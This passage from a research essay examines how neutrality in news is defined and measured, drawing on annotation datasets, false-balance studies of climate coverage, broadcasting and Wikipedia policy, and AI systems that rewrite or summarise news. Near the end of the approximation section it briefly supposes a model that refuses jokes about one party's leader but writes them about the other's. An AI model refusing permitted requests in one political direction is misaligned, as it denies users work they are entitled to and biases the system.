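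Two annotators marked each set of articles separately and then agreed on a final version. Their separate marks overlapped poorly, with a score of 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, where 1 would mean identical passages. Each annotator's marks matched the final version much better, at 0.70 and 0.56, as expected, since the annotators had written that version themselves.

Calling an article centrist gives only a weak indication of how many biased sentences it contains. Using articles from BASIL, Chen and colleagues gave a program the number of sentences marked as biased in each article and had it predict whether annotators had called the article centrist or leaning. The program was right for 65% of 60 test articles, while always guessing "leaning" would have been right for 52%. The best combination of features reached 67%. Chen and colleagues conclude that sentence-level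 judgements do not "add up" to a judgement of the article.

A larger dataset, BABE, looks better suited to the question because it includes centre outlets. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) took 3,700 sentences from 14 American outlets chosen with the AllSides chart. Five master's students, trained as annotators, labelled each sentence, and the majority determined the final label. They labelled 49% of the sentences biased, with moderate agreement of 0.40.

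The paper does not break the 49% down by outlet leaning, and its figures for individual outlets are only in its online repository. Even a breakdown would not give the rate for centre outlets, because the researchers picked sentences by hand and aimed to include more biased sentences than neutral ones. Of the 3,700 sentences, 1,700 come from *MBIC*, which charts its labels by outlet leaning, but the chart largely reflects the use of centre outlets as a source of unbiased examples.

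Newer datasets do not fill the gap:

- Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, had three researchers label about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine. Agreement was high, at 0.65 to 0.68. The labels record whom a text is biased against, and the results are not grouped by outlet leaning.
- *You Are What You Read* (2026), a collection of Hindi news, gives figures by publisher. Annotators found bias in 68 of 110 articles from Aaj Tak and 27 of 68 from Dainik Bhaskar, but the paper does not sort the publishers into left, centre and right.
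- *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* drew on 54 articles from all five AllSides categories. Three researchers marked biased words in statements from them. All three agreed on 119 words, and they settled on 97 more after discussion. The final 15 statements were chosen to balance levels of bias and political slants, so they cannot show how often each category is biased.
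- Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, used 300 articles from 39 left, centre and right outlets, but their main results compare definitions of bias instead of outlets.

The labels in some datasets cannot be used to measure bias in centre-rated text because they define all of it as unbiased. *IndiVec* (2024), for example, uses a collection of AllSides articles in which every left or right article counts as biased and every centre article as "non-biased".

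Measuring the rate would not be especially difficult. Researchers could draw sentences at random from centre-rated outlets, mix them with sentences from other outlets, and give them to annotators who don't know the source. The annotators would also need to see the rest of each article, since many biased facts look harmless on their own.

### What the annotators' marks depend on

Even a well-designed study would count what its annotators regard as bias, and their judgements vary a great deal. Members of the public called 60% of the 1,700 sentences from *MBIC* biased, while eight trained students who later labelled the same sentences called 44% biased. Spinde, Plank and colleagues consider the students' labels better, partly because the students agreed with one another more, but say they cannot guarantee that an expert is fully neutral.

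Ratings also depend on how bias is defined. Wessel and colleagues asked 354 Americans how far they agreed, from 1 to 6, that an article contained "linguistic bias". The average rating was 3.77 among participants told that this meant biased word choice and 2.97 among those told that it meant demeaning labels. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average article was rated somewhat biased under the first definition but not under the second. For political bias, the definition made much less difference, and people given the same definition agreed more (0.56, compared with 0.17 for linguistic bias).

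Quotations are another source of disagreement. Fan and colleagues count a slanted quotation as bias in the article. The annotators for *You Are What You Read* normally ignore what politicians say and count it as bias only if an article relies on a single speaker or keeps repeating one controversial statement. Under that rule, O'Rourke's remark might not have counted against the *Times*.

Such choices can greatly change the results. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) reports that 1.63% of Fox News articles in 2023 contained biased language. In BASIL, the average Fox article has 5.7 biased passages. The articles and methods differ, but Fox's writing is unlikely to have changed that much.

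Programs trained on one dataset have trouble with another for similar reasons. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) trained several programs on BABE and tested them on BASIL, where their scores fell by 15 to 21 percentage points. This is partly because BABE covers biased wording, while most of the bias in BASIL is informational.

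Annotators' own politics can also affect their marks. Fan and colleagues report that a liberal annotator might mark the fact that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as negative bias because the annotator dislikes the law. In *MBIC*, annotators with similar politics agreed with one another more often. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that 44.3% of the *MBIC* annotators were left-leaning, 26.7% right-leaning and 29.1% centre. Wessel and colleagues found a much weaker influence, with political orientation shifting ratings by at most a tenth of a point. Annotators' politics may therefore matter less than the definition of bias they are given, at least when that definition is clear.

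Even high agreement would show only that people applied a standard consistently, not that the standard was right. The three researchers who worked with Banik and colleagues followed one set of guidelines and met every week to resolve doubtful cases. Their guidelines define unbiased text as objective reporting that represents all sides fairly and avoids loaded language. Three people trained in this way might all accept "militant" as the neutral word for an armed fighter, while many readers would call it a euphemism for "terrorist".

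Agreement means even less when annotators see a suggested label first. For *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a tool that tracks news coverage, language models label the articles and people check the labels instead of producing their own. A checker may accept a plausible label they would not have chosen.

BASIL's annotators treated a fact as relevant rather than slanted if another outlet's article on the same event included it. This rule helps guard against personal prejudice, but a slanted fact in all three articles would probably go unmarked. A marked sentence in a centrist article is therefore good evidence that careful readers can object to it, but the absence of a mark is weaker evidence of neutrality, because annotators who share the writer's assumptions are unlikely to notice them.

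## Other definitions of neutrality and where they conflict

A centre rating is only one way to define neutral text. Journalists, regulators, encyclopedia editors and computer scientists have proposed at least seven others. According to these, a text is neutral if:

- it contains no loaded words
- it gives each side equal space
- it gives each view weight in proportion to the evidence, or to its presence in published sources
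- it is equally far from the left-wing and right-wing versions of the story
- readers cannot tell which side its author is on
- opposing groups accept it equally
- it includes every reasonable view

Most of these definitions would rule out an article that insults one party from start to finish. They conflict in harder cases, where a writer can often satisfy one only by violating another.

### Calm words and equal distance

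Liu, Luo and colleagues treat neutrality largely as a lack of emotional language, which is practical because a program can measure it. The usual objection is that some facts are upsetting in any honest wording, so an accurate report of a massacre would score as less neutral than a press release that covers one up.

Their summarising system, NeutraSum, also aims for equal distance, so a summary should be about as similar to left-wing articles as to right-wing ones. The rule favours neither side, and nobody has to decide in advance what an unbiased text looks like. But the target shifts when either side changes its coverage. Suppose a left-wing paper puts a crowd at 50,000, a right-wing paper puts it at 10,000, and the true number is 12,000. The midpoint is 30,000, and the left-wing paper could push it higher by exaggerating more.

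A text can also be equally far from both sides because it is unrelated to either, like a soup recipe. Liu, Luo and colleagues recognise that equal distance alone does not teach a system what neutral writing looks like, so they also train it to imitate AllSides roundups.

### Equal space and false balance

Many journalists pursue neutrality through balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, quote the media scholar Robert Entman, who wrote that balance requires reporters to present legitimate spokespeople for the conflicting sides and give them "roughly equal attention". Reporters then don't have to decide who is right, which few have the time or expertise to do on a scientific question. But equal time is not perfectly fair even between equally good arguments, because, as Boykoff and Boykoff point out, a new idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one.

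The best-known objection to equal space is that it can produce false balance, where a text presents two views as equally credible although the evidence strongly favours one. Boykoff and Boykoff examined whether American newspapers did this with global warming. They analysed a sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories they found in four leading papers (the *Wall Street Journal*, *Los Angeles Times*, *New York Times* and *Washington Post*) from 1988 to 2002. They compared the coverage with the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

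Of the 340 articles that dealt with the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, making clear which view had more support. Boykoff and Boykoff consider these articles the closest to the science. The rest split almost evenly between articles that mainly cast doubt on the human contribution and articles that presented only the human contribution.

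A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* story shows how false balance works. It reported that "some scientists believe" carbon dioxide is dangerously overheating the planet, but that "skeptics contend" there is no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. Both halves accurately report what people thought, but together they suggest that scientists were evenly divided.

The problem has since become much smaller, at least on this question. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) analysed 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately and 150, or just under 6%, were falsely balanced. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since the later one covers other newspapers and includes letters and editorials. McAllister and colleagues note that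 researchers still often cite the 2004 figures as evidence of a continuing problem.

### Facts, values and due weight

Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles on what governments should do about warming. They classed 78% as balanced because they gave similar attention to options ranging from voluntary and cautious to mandatory and urgent. They count this as a failure too, arguing that scientists broadly agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action.

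Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts their finding about the science but objects that they conflate the science with the question of what ought to be done. The objection seems largely right. Research can estimate how much warming a policy would prevent and whether voluntary schemes cut emissions, but it cannot settle how much people today should pay to protect people a century from now.

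McAllister and colleagues cite research in which 97% of the relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change. If an 800-word article divided its space by expert agreement, the dissenters would get 24 words, compared with 400 if both sides got equal space. If 55% of the public supported a carbon tax and 45% opposed it, dividing the same space by public support would give supporters 440 words and opponents 360, and few readers would notice the difference from an equal split.

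The two rules can still conflict on a value question if one side is small. Evidence alone cannot set the proportions on such a question, so they have to be based on something else, such as public opinion, the positions of elected politicians or the published literature. These sources can differ a great deal. For example, half the voters may support a view that most professors reject.

British broadcasting rules let editors judge how much weight to give each view. *Section five* of the code published by Ofcom, the regulator, defines "due" impartiality as not favouring one side, to a degree appropriate to the subject and the programme. It does not require equal time for every view or the inclusion of every argument. On major political controversies, broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views and give them "due weight", either in one programme or across several clearly linked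 ones.

The *Broadcasting Act 1990*, as it stood in 1997, required the regulator's rules to indicate that due impartiality does not mean "absolute neutrality on every issue" or detachment from "fundamental democratic principles". So a broadcaster would not have to find an opponent of free elections to balance a supporter. This is sensible, but "due" is vague enough that two honest editors could apply it to the same debate and produce quite different programmes.

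Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy gives its editors more guidance. Articles must represent, fairly and proportionately, all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Editors who disagree about abortion may still agree on what the published sources contain.

Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has become one of its critics, objects in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that someone must first decide which sources are reliable, and that people with different worldviews trust different ones. One of his examples is the theory that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory. He says Wikipedia's editors spent the first few years either leaving it out or calling it a conspiracy theory, although mainstream scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021. If so, the policy probably failed because the choice of sources had already decided the outcome, not because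 editors counted carelessly. Sanger accepts, however, that no encyclopedia can represent every crank, so his own approach would also need someone to decide which views to leave out.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) turned Wikipedia's neutrality policy into an eight-part definition for language models that judged articles about politicians. The definition combines several of the ideas listed above, including proportionate coverage, not taking sides and avoiding judgemental language, but gives no rule for cases where they conflict. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 200 articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The models may have learned a similar idea of neutrality in training, or the definition may have had little influence on them.

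### What readers can tell and what they accept

Sanger prefers what he describes as Wikipedia's original standard, that a reader should be unable to tell which position the authors take on a controversy. This standard is easy to understand and leaves the conclusion to the reader. On a settled factual question, however, it leads back to false balance, because an article that makes clear what the evidence shows also reveals what its author probably thinks. A skilled propagandist could also pass the test by choosing facts carefully and keeping a level tone.

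Fairness does not always require authors to hide their side. Ofcom bars broadcasting companies from airing their own opinions on political controversies, but it lets many presenters outside the news state theirs, provided that alternative views are adequately represented. A programme can therefore be duly impartial even when its presenter openly takes a side.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on work about conflict mediation to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to maintain trust on both sides. They therefore look for the response that opposing groups approve of equally, among those where neither group's approval can rise without lowering the other's, and call this maximum equal approval. A refusal to answer might have no slant, but it would fail if another response pleased both groups more. The definition also works without a left-right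 scale, because researchers can survey the two sides of any dispute.

One objection is that both sides might approve of a comforting falsehood. Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that having to satisfy opponents would also encourage accuracy, but have not tested this.

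Abortion is a hard case even among value questions. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for an answer that presented both sides than for one that took theirs. Each side got one paragraph, so Stray and colleagues attribute the difference to disapproval of including the other side at all. If a group objects to any mention of its opponents' arguments, a writer who wants its approval has a reason to omit those arguments.

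The last definition in the list, "reasonable pluralism", would not allow that. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 paper by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, takes the name from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people in a free society hold conflicting but reasonable views. A response that includes all of these views gives readers the widest choice. But Rawls left "reasonable" vague, so someone still has to decide which views qualify. Such responses also tend to be long, and presenting weak views beside strong ones risks false balance.

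### The Texas ruling under each definition

In October 2021 a federal appeals court let Texas keep enforcing a law against abortions after the detection of a "fetal heartbeat", usually at about six weeks of pregnancy. Liu, Luo and colleagues print extracts from three news articles about the ruling, together with the AllSides roundup:

- **Left:** The "controversial" law will stay in place for now. The ruling is "a blow" to campaigners for abortion rights, who wanted the law suspended while the courts debate whether it is constitutional.
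- **Centre:** Texas "can continue banning most abortions" after the court rejected the Biden administration's attempt to stop the law, "the nation's biggest curb to abortion in nearly 50 years".
- **Right:** The court will allow "Texas's heartbeat abortion law", under which private citizens can sue providers who perform abortions once a heartbeat is detectable.
- **AllSides roundup:** Texas can keep enforcing the law, which is "known as The Heartbeat Act". "The ban" applies once a fetal heartbeat is detectable, and citizens can sue anyone who helps with an abortion. The roundup then describes how left, centre and right outlets framed the story.

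The table applies the seven definitions to these texts. The first row follows word scores that Liu, Luo and colleagues report. The verdicts in the other rows are judgements that a reader could dispute.

| Definition | Left | Centre | Right | Roundup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loaded words | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Equal space | Fails | Passes by default | Passes by default | Passes |
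| Weight by evidence | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Equal distance | Fails | Fails | Fails | Roughly passes |
| Author's side hidden | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Passes |
| Equal approval | Needs a survey | Needs a survey | Needs a survey | Needs a survey |
| Every reasonable view | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |

"By default" means the extract gives neither side's arguments. This is a little unfair to the three articles, since a newspaper could include the arguments later in the article, and Ofcom would let a broadcaster include them in a linked programme.

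The verdicts on loaded words look odd because the word list is crude. Liu, Luo and colleagues use a pleasantness scale from 0 to 1, counting words below 0.35 as negative and words above 0.65 as positive. The left-wing extract fails because "controversial" scores 0.27 and "blow" 0.32. "Curb" scores 0.47, so it counts as neither. The roundup also fails, because "sue" scores 0.22, lower than "blow", even though this law works through lawsuits by private citizens and any accurate account has to mention them.

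The words that divide the two sides are different ones:

The word **"ban"** is accurate because the law prohibits abortion after a certain point, so a definition of neutrality based on evidence would allow it. Supporters of the law might object that the word suggests a total prohibition. A writer who wanted equal approval from both sides might choose "restricts", but critics could call that a euphemism for a law that stops most abortions.

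**"Heartbeat"** is part of the law's official name, but its drafters also chose the word to win sympathy for the law. Many doctors dispute the term because the heart has not fully formed at six weeks. The right-wing extract uses it as an ordinary description. The roundup says the law is "known as" the Heartbeat Act, which hides the author's view better, but then mentions a "fetal heartbeat" as a plain fact. The roundup therefore passes the test of hiding the author's side, but its wording can still be challenged on the evidence.

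The word "curb" is calm, but it describes the law as a loss of freedom. A supporter could describe the same change as the biggest gain in protection for the unborn in nearly 50 years. Liu, Luo and colleagues say that the centre article's viewpoint is comparable to the left-wing one's, so it fails on equal distance.

NeutraSum's own summary of the ruling has a worse problem, because it reverses the opponents' position. It ends with the claim that supporters consider the law necessary to protect women's health, while opponents say it "does not go far enough". The main opponents, including the abortion-rights advocates in the left-wing extract, thought the law went much too far. Liu, Luo and colleagues describe the summary's ending as a neutral perspective on both sides' attitudes. It gives each side one clause and does not reveal an author's preference, but it would still breach Ofcom's code,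 which forbids broadcasters to misrepresent views.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

Because the definitions conflict, a text cannot always satisfy all of them. Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that full political neutrality is impossible under any definition, partly because a writer cannot avoid taking a position. They argue that moderate views are also political, that staying silent helps whichever side is stronger, and that even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.

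They also give technical reasons. Language models learn from text people wrote and ratings people gave, and both contain bias. Models also produce answers partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

A third argument relies on philosophers' distinction between neutral intentions and neutral effects. Fisher and colleagues quote Rawls, who wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine, such as a religion, over another. A government that introduced religious freedom could meet this standard even if one church then lost half its members to its rivals, though the policy's effects would not have been neutral.

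News writing can also be judged by the writer's intention or by its effect on readers. An editor who chooses "ban" because it is the plainest accurate word has a neutral intention, even if the word turns some readers against the law. Sanger's test is based on signs of the author's intention. Equal approval is a narrow test of effect, since two groups could like an article equally even if it moved both to the left.

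Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can verify neutrality of effect or of intention, because outcomes are uncertain and intentions are hidden. For effects, this seems too strong. Researchers can show different versions of an article to randomly chosen readers and compare their opinions afterwards, although they cannot trace the article's effect on a whole society over many years. Intentions are also a poor standard for AI systems. As Fisher and colleagues note, biased training data often makes a model biased without anyone intending it, so a developer's good intentions are weak evidence that the output is neutral.

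### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
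| One output | Avoidance | It gives a related fact instead of an answer | The fact can look like an endorsement |
| One output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| One output | Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It cannot tailor answers to individual users |
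| One system | Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes its known biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

Some of these approximate neutrality only loosely. Under reflective neutrality, a conservative would read about the "heartbeat law" and a liberal about the "abortion ban", and neither text would be more neutral than the newspaper articles. Labelling a biased answer is useful, but it does not change the answer.

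Fisher and colleagues also tested which output-level methods some models of the time used. For questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they decided the right response was a direct answer with no attempt at neutrality. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time. Rights are a matter of values, so the researchers were exempting certain values from neutrality, much as the *Broadcasting Act 1990* did with democratic principles. Many people would agree with the exemption, but it is a political judgement.

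Most arguments that full neutrality is impossible don't show that approximating it is pointless. The argument that moderation is a political position defeats only the idea that neutrality means standing in the middle. The argument that neutrality depends on tolerance matters little when two parties both accept tolerance and want a fair account of their dispute. Sanger similarly says that a text is neutral relative to a range of views. An encyclopedia of American politics can take the constitutional right to own guns for granted, but the same wording would look biased in a British one. Fisher and colleagues also accept that some limited forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the underlying values.

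A more serious difficulty is that "closer to neutral" means different things under different definitions. This doesn't always matter. If an article called the Texas law a "cruel abortion law", deleting "cruel" would improve it under several definitions and probably make it worse under none. But replacing "ban" with "Heartbeat Act" would please some readers and annoy others, and it might make the text less accurate. Nobody can say whether that edit brings the text closer to neutral without first choosing a definition.

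Approximation can also fail when developers check only one level. Suppose a model refuses to write jokes about one party's leader but writes them about the other's. Each refusal looks cautious on its own, and Fisher and colleagues count refusal as an approximation of neutrality. But they warn that refusing in only one political direction can make the whole system biased. A developer would discover this bias only by comparing the model's answers about both leaders.

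## Systems that rewrite or summarise news, and what each was trained to imitate

To train a system to write neutrally, researchers have to give it text to imitate. Since 2020 they have used articles from centre-rated outlets, corrections by Wikipedia editors and AllSides roundups. Some have added rules about how a summary should relate to the left-wing and right-wing coverage. The systems from before 2025 used small language models and made some mistakes that a current model would rarely make. The choice of text to imitate still matters, because a more capable model would copy the text's faults more faithfully.

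### Text that a classifier takes for neutral

Liu and colleagues published their rewriting system in 2021. For headlines, they used 6,447 articles that AllSides had listed between 2012 and 2018, and counted those with a centre label as neutral. For full articles, they collected about 360,000 texts from May 2018 to May 2019, and counted a text as neutral if its outlet had a "mixed" audience in a survey Pew published in 2014. The full-article labels were therefore based on each outlet's audience about four years earlier.

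The system first trains a detector to sort articles into liberal, neutral and conservative. It then scores each sentence by how much its words contributed to the detector's decision and rewrites only those above a threshold that the user sets, so most of the article stays the same. When the researchers removed the detector, the success rate on liberal articles fell from 53% to 37%.

The second step uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs that train against each other. The generator rewrites a sentence to fit a requested label. The discriminator tries to tell rewritten sentences from real ones, and it also judges which label a sentence fits. During training, the generator tries to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

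$$L = 0.1\,L_1 + 0.5\,L_2 + 0.4\,L_3$$

$L_1$ is for fluency. The generator receives a sentence with its words shuffled and has to restore the order. $L_2$ protects the content. The generator turns a sentence into a neutral one and then back again, and the penalty grows with the difference between the result and the original. $L_3$ is the only penalty that concerns neutrality:

$$L_3 = -\log P(\text{neutral} \mid x')$$

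Here $x'$ is the rewritten sentence and $P$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to "neutral". The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 1.6 if it is 20%. The generator therefore learns to produce whatever the discriminator associates with the neutral label.

A separate classifier, trained on the same kinds of label, rated 59% of the rewritten liberal headlines and 61% of the rewritten conservative ones as neutral. For full articles, the figures were 53% and 43%.

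Liu and colleagues print two neutralised headlines:

- **Originally liberal:** "Trump Dreamers Plan path to citizenship, Concessions From Democrats" became "Trump Immigration Plan Demands Tough Concessions From Democrats".
- **Originally conservative:** "Senate approves budget in crucial step for Trump's tax overhaul" became "Senate narrowly Approves budget, paving way for tax reform".

In the first, the system replaced "Dreamers", a sympathetic name for immigrants who came to the United States illegally as children, with the plainer "Immigration". That change is reasonable, but the system also deleted the path to citizenship, which the plan offered, and added "Demands Tough" to what the plan asked for, so the "neutral" headline presents a bargain as an ultimatum.

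In the second, "narrowly" is probably true, since the Senate passed a budget by 51 votes to 49 in October 2017. But the original headline does not give the margin, so the system apparently added the word because it fitted the label. "Tax reform" is also a doubtful improvement on "tax overhaul", because "reform", unlike "overhaul", suggests a change for the better and was the word the bill's Republican supporters preferred.

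The content penalty may explain why the system can add such words. It compares the original sentence only with the version that has been converted to neutral and back, not with the neutral version itself. Adding "narrowly" to the neutral version doesn't increase this penalty if the generator deletes the word on the way back, and it lowers $L_3$ if the discriminator associates words like it with neutral headlines.

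Two examples cannot show how often this happens, but Liu and colleagues warn that their system can change an article's underlying message. They aimed to keep an article's political views but express them in a way that readers on either side would find palatable, which is slightly different from removing bias. They suggest that social media platforms could show each user a version that suits their taste.

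### Leaning or house style

Before Liu and colleagues' project, the standard set of headlines came from only five outlets. They worried that a model might be "just learning the writing style of the media outlets". If the neutral outlets all wrote "Mr. Trump" and the others wrote "Trump", a classifier could sort the articles by that habit alone. A rewriting system could then get its output classed as neutral by adding "Mr." before the name, without changing the slant.

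They responded by building the larger collection of full articles, which covers 22 outlets by one count in their paper and 13 by another. This makes the quirks of any one newsroom less important. But each outlet has only one label, so the program cannot learn to separate an outlet's house style from its label. They also kept the five-outlet set for headlines, to compare their system fairly with earlier work, and their best results come from that set, despite their concerns about it.

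Another reason for doubt is the detector's accuracy, which was 0.93 out of 1 at sorting full articles. When Fan and colleagues had people read articles without knowing the outlet, they called more than half of the Huffington Post articles centrist. The comparison is rough because the articles and labels differ. Still, if a program can identify an outlet's political label from articles that seem centrist to careful readers, it is probably relying partly on something other than slant. Researchers could check by training a program on some outlets and testing it on others. Liu and colleagues report splitting their data into training and test sets but do not mention keeping any outlets out of the training set.

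### Copying centre articles

In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation*, also from 2021, a team in Hong Kong used centre outlets more directly. They gave a language model a left-wing and a right-wing article about the same event and trained it to reproduce the article a centre-rated outlet had published on it. The training set had 580 such events.

The team describes its data as only "weakly" labelled because there is no single correct way to write a neutral article, and even the most neutral publisher has to judge which information is important. It used centre articles as the target anyway, noting that other researchers treat centre publishers as free of bias.

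Their best system also learned to recognise sentences that use propaganda techniques such as name-calling. They hoped this would stop it from writing such sentences. With this extra task, 23% of its articles contained a passage that annotators had marked as biased in the sources, compared with 42% without it.

The printed samples are less convincing. In one pair of articles on Barack Obama's gun control proposals, the team consider the better system's version more neutral because it uses "address" where the other has "curb". But the full phrase is "address a growing gun violence crisis", while the other version refers only to "gun violence". The two sides disagreed partly about whether there was a growing crisis. The other version makes a different mistake by describing "gun-control advocates" as expected opponents of the plan, when they were its most likely supporters.

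Another pair is about the speech that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu planned to give to the US Congress in 2015. The first system's version quotes Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, calling the speech "destructive" to relations between the countries. The better system's version mentions only "tensions". The team count this as an improvement because the quotation is provocative. The change makes the article calmer, but it removes an important part of the story, which is that the president's own adviser publicly rebuked the speech.

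### Wikipedia editors' corrections

A centre article and a partisan article usually differ in many ways unrelated to bias. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, avoided this problem by training on editors' corrections rather than outlet ratings. They collected 423,823 Wikipedia revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor had cited the site's neutrality policy. Filtering left about 180,000 pairs of sentences, one from before each edit and one from after. Editors revised only four words on average, so a pair shows fairly precisely what the editor objected to.

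They built two systems and trained both on the simplest cases, where the editor had changed or deleted a single word. The first estimates how likely each word is to be biased, then passes these estimates to a second program that rewrites the sentence. The other rewrites the sentence in one step. The first system made exactly the same change as the editor in 46% of the test sentences, and the other did so in 45%.

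Those figures slightly understate how well the system did, because a biased word can have several good replacements. Pryzant and colleagues looked at 50 of the errors. In 42% of them, the system had made a different edit from the editor's, and the researchers judged four-fifths of these edits valid. In another 38%, the system had left the sentence unchanged.

The method works well when a verb presents an accusation as a fact. One system changed "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "described as an unprincipled politician", which reports the charge without endorsing it. Other cases show that the editors' corrections are themselves open to dispute:

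| Before | Editor's version | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| "Marriage is a holy union" | "a personal union" | Replaces a religious view of marriage with an individual one |
| "Jewish forces overcome Arab militants" | "Arab forces" | Few, since both sides now get the same noun |
| "His exploitation of leased labor" | "His use of leased labor" | May hide real mistreatment |

The last sentence covers 1874 to 1894, so it probably refers to convict leasing, in which American states hired out prisoners to private businesses, often in brutal conditions. If so, "exploitation" is accurate, and the edit makes the sentence calmer but less informative. Pryzant and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest that a more sophisticated system would check facts, because a word that takes something for granted is not subjective if that thing is true.

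The researchers' own system lets users select which word to change. When the researchers selected "massacre" in a sentence about the Lapa massacre, the system changed the phrase to "Lapa incident". An editor would need to know what happened at Lapa to make that change, but the system makes it when instructed and cannot check the facts.

Liu and colleagues compared their own headlines with headlines rewritten by the method of Pryzant and his team. Liu's classifier accepted 48% of the liberal headlines and 45% of the conservative ones rewritten by Pryzant's method, compared with 59% and 61% for Liu's own. Liu and colleagues present the lower scores as worse, but if Pryzant's system had learned only from Wikipedia, it was not trained to sound like a centre-rated outlet. The lower scores may show only that the two teams had different targets.

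Wikipedia corrections are a better source for learning about wording than centre articles are, but single-word edits do little about informational bias.

### Learning from the AllSides roundup

In 2022 Lee and colleagues, including much of the Hong Kong team, changed the target from centre articles to the AllSides roundup. The centre article became an input, alongside the left-wing and right-wing articles.

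The researchers used BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, and trained and validated it on 2,276 events. They noticed that an article's headline usually reveals its framing, so their best system, NeuS-Title, writes a neutral headline first and then uses it to guide the summary. They also shuffled the three articles so the model would not learn to rely on their position.

The paper's main example is a Democratic investigation of Trump in 2019. The right-wing article begins "Democrats are desperate to take down President Donald Trump" and calls an earlier investigation "a waste of time and taxpayer money". A simple program that picks out representative sentences returned both remarks. A version of BART trained on the roundups, but without headlines, copied the second remark and presented it as fact. Training the model to imitate neutral summaries therefore did not stop it from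 repeating a partisan opinion.

NeuS-Title did better. Its output included the fact that a committee had requested documents from 81 people and entities close to Trump, but it named the House Select Committee on Intelligence, while the source articles refer to the House Judiciary Committee. A neutral tone may make such an error harder to notice, since nothing in the sentence would make a reader suspicious.

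Lee and colleagues also found that a summariser can add bias that was not in any source, although they had assumed that bias came from the articles and that their task was to filter it out. In one case, the source reported that Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story. A summariser trained on ordinary news summaries added made-up tweets in which he accused "the fake news media" of working overtime.

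### Reducing the difference between the sides

Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, kept the roundup as the target but added an exercise. Besides writing the neutral summary, the model has to produce the right-wing article from the left-wing one, and the left-wing article from the right-wing one. The total penalty is

$$L = L_{\text{summary}} + \lambda L_{\text{polar}}$$

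where $L_{\text{summary}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the roundup, $L_{\text{polar}}$ measures how badly it predicts the opposing articles, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the exercise.

Bang and colleagues taught a system neutrality by having it practise slanted writing in both directions. They reason that this makes the model focus on what the two articles in each pair have in common. When they trained it in only one direction, the output contained more emotionally charged language and drifted towards the opposite side. The exercise worked best with pairs of articles that shared few words, a rough sign that they covered different facts. Adding centre articles made the results slightly worse.

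One of their samples concerns Trump's visit to a church near the White House in June 2020, after officers had cleared protesters from the area:

- **Left:** "Officers fire tear gas on peaceful protesters", to make way for what the headline calls a "photo op"
- **Centre:** "Tear gas, threats for protesters before Trump visits church"
- **Right:** "Trump Pays Homage To Church Burned In Riots With Bible In Hand"
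- **AllSides:** "Controversy Surrounds Trump Church Visit, Dispersal of Protesters"
- **System:** "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests"

Bang and colleagues consider this a success, partly because the system wrote "protests" where the right-wing headline had "riots". But it left out the removal of the protesters, which is in the left-wing, centre and AllSides headlines, and kept the fire, which is only in the right-wing one. The full articles may overlap more, but judging by the headlines, the system did not find the common ground, and its version is closest to the right-wing one.

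In another sample, the left-wing headline reported that Trump had returned to campaigning while "falsely claiming" that the coronavirus was "disappearing". The system wrote "Trump Holds First Public Event Since Contracting COVID-19", omitting both the claim and the fact that it was false. For a set of articles predicting the result of the 2018 elections, it produced "Midterm elections in the U.S. Election", which neither side could object to but which contains no news.

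### Equal distance from both sides

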